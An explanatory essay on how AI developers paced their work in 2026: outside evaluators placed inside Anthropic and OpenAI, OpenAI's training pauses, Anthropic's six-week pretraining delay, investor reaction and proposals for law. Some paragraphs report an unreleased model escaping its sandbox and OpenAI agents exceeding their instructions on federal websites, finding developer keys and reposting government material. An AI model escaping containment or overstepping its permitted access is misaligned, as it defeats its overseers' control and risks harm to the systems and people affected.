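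METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the closest thing AI developers have to a shared inspector. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI included METR among four outside assessors that would work inside the company. METR's staff could in principle know whether both companies were being careful, but they have to protect each company's secrets, so they may not be able to tell one what they have learned at the other. Even a short public statement that both had met the same standard would make the assurance that both are being careful much more believable.

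### What happened when one developer slowed down?

A company can also differ from the majority by being more careful. If compliance spreads the way defection may, some of the others should follow.

OpenAI was the first large developer to stop training in 2026, but it did not do so to set an example. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company halted development in July, after the disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

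In September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with a three-step plan. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access. Second, democratic governments and the industry would jointly control the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

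OpenAI copied that step almost at once. By 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman accepted that a greater focus on safety would have drawbacks, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American AI companies. OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors followed two months later, though each assessor works within an agreed scope. This is the clearest example of one AI developer raising its standards because another had. It is better evidence than most cases of developers lowering their standards to match a rival, because Altman described it as a match.

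OpenAI's earlier pause in July and a series of incidents involving its agents suggest that it would probably have paused a second time without Amodei's essay. The second pause is easier to misread because it came on 25 September, less than two weeks after Altman endorsed a slower pace. Only hours before it stopped training its latest models, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one, agents found developer keys to Department of Education data, although they collected only public information. In another, they took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

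Two months later, on 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of Anthropic's own. The company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts on human intentions and values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him explaining it as a wish "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

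Anthropic paused nine months after giving up its general promise to do so. None of the promises to delay in its appendix seems to have required this, since Amodei did not claim that Anthropic had a long lead or that all its rivals had become careful. A competitor clause shows what a company has reserved the right to do, but it may be a poor guide to what the company will do.

### How much did Anthropic give up?

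*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), posted to LessWrong for discussion, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". He wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival and about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese models.

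The effect on the world is probably far smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. One company can give up much of its lead and hardly slow the field, because its competitors' work and its own smaller experiments continue.

Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. LessWrong commenter Roger Dearnaley thought that people who saw only a delay were overlooking this. The new transfers may cost more than the delay, since the training run is due to start in January but the transfers have no end date.

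A third measure shows how far a company will go alone. Amodei wants all developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this wait as experimental and limited to research that aims to make future models more capable. The difference roughly indicates how much of the longer delay Anthropic thinks competition makes impractical to adopt alone.

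### Did rivals follow, and did investors object?

No other developer seems to have announced a similar delay in the days after Anthropic's. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and offered a starting point for shared safety standards. They want developers to agree on these limits, with safeguards before each step up in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

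OpenAI therefore matched Anthropic on evaluators, which required little sacrifice, but answered the delay with a plan that would bind everyone. A company that wants to slow down but fears losing ground might do this, and so might one that would rather talk about slowing down than do it. One week is too short to tell which describes OpenAI. An agreement may be hard to reach in any case. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to employees three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will soon find it difficult to get every leading developer to agree.

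Amodei thinks that competition for staff can spread good practices without any agreement. He asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the effect but worries that candidates may praise the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts people. Amodei's account is also an anecdote from someone with an interest in the conclusion. If he is right, rivals have a selfish reason to follow a good example, which players in the laboratory games lack.

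Investors did not punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and Nolan reports that they rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026), a Korean market report, reports that they closed up 15.86 percent at $106.45. The gain added about $190 billion to the company's market value.

That day's trading is weak evidence that investors reward caution. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose 1.45 percent, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 7.4 percent. Some buyers were probably looking for a bargain, because Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before. Investors may also have been impressed by the company's technology, whatever they thought of the delay. Reuters reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand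 quantum computers, and rumours of a breakthrough had circulated over the weekend.

The share price is better evidence against the opposite claim, that shareholders won't let a listed company slow down. If investors had expected Anthropic to lose its place in the race because of the delay, only very good news elsewhere could have hidden the effect on the price. They may have thought six weeks was too short to matter, in which case they might react differently to a year's delay.

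### Should the companies be setting the pace?

One objection to all these pauses is that the companies decide for themselves when to stop and restart. OpenAI resumes when it is confident, and Anthropic will begin training in January if it is satisfied. Anthropic accepts the objection in principle. Its Responsible Scaling Policy says the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

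An agreement between competitors to hold back their products could be as illegal as the dressmakers' boycott, even if its real purpose is safety. Amodei has asked for a waiver from American antitrust law so that developers can coordinate. Constantin notes that Europe has no authority that could be asked for one. The leading companies would also have an incentive to choose limits that suited them, such as one just above their own best model that a newcomer could not afford to meet.

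In his November essay Amodei therefore called for a law. It would require risk assessments, testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. He wants states to remain free to set stricter rules, and people to remain able to sue a company for harm it causes even if it complied with the law. Mowshowitz disagrees with much of the essay but agrees with him on both points. They also agree that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

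After agreeing with Xi Jinping in September to share information on the dangers of AI, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it was leading China. Without a law, a developer that wants a slower pace can either slow down alone or ask its rivals to slow down too. Anthropic has done both, and its next decision is due in January. The outside evaluators who now work there can publish what they find, but they do not seem to have the power to stop the training run.
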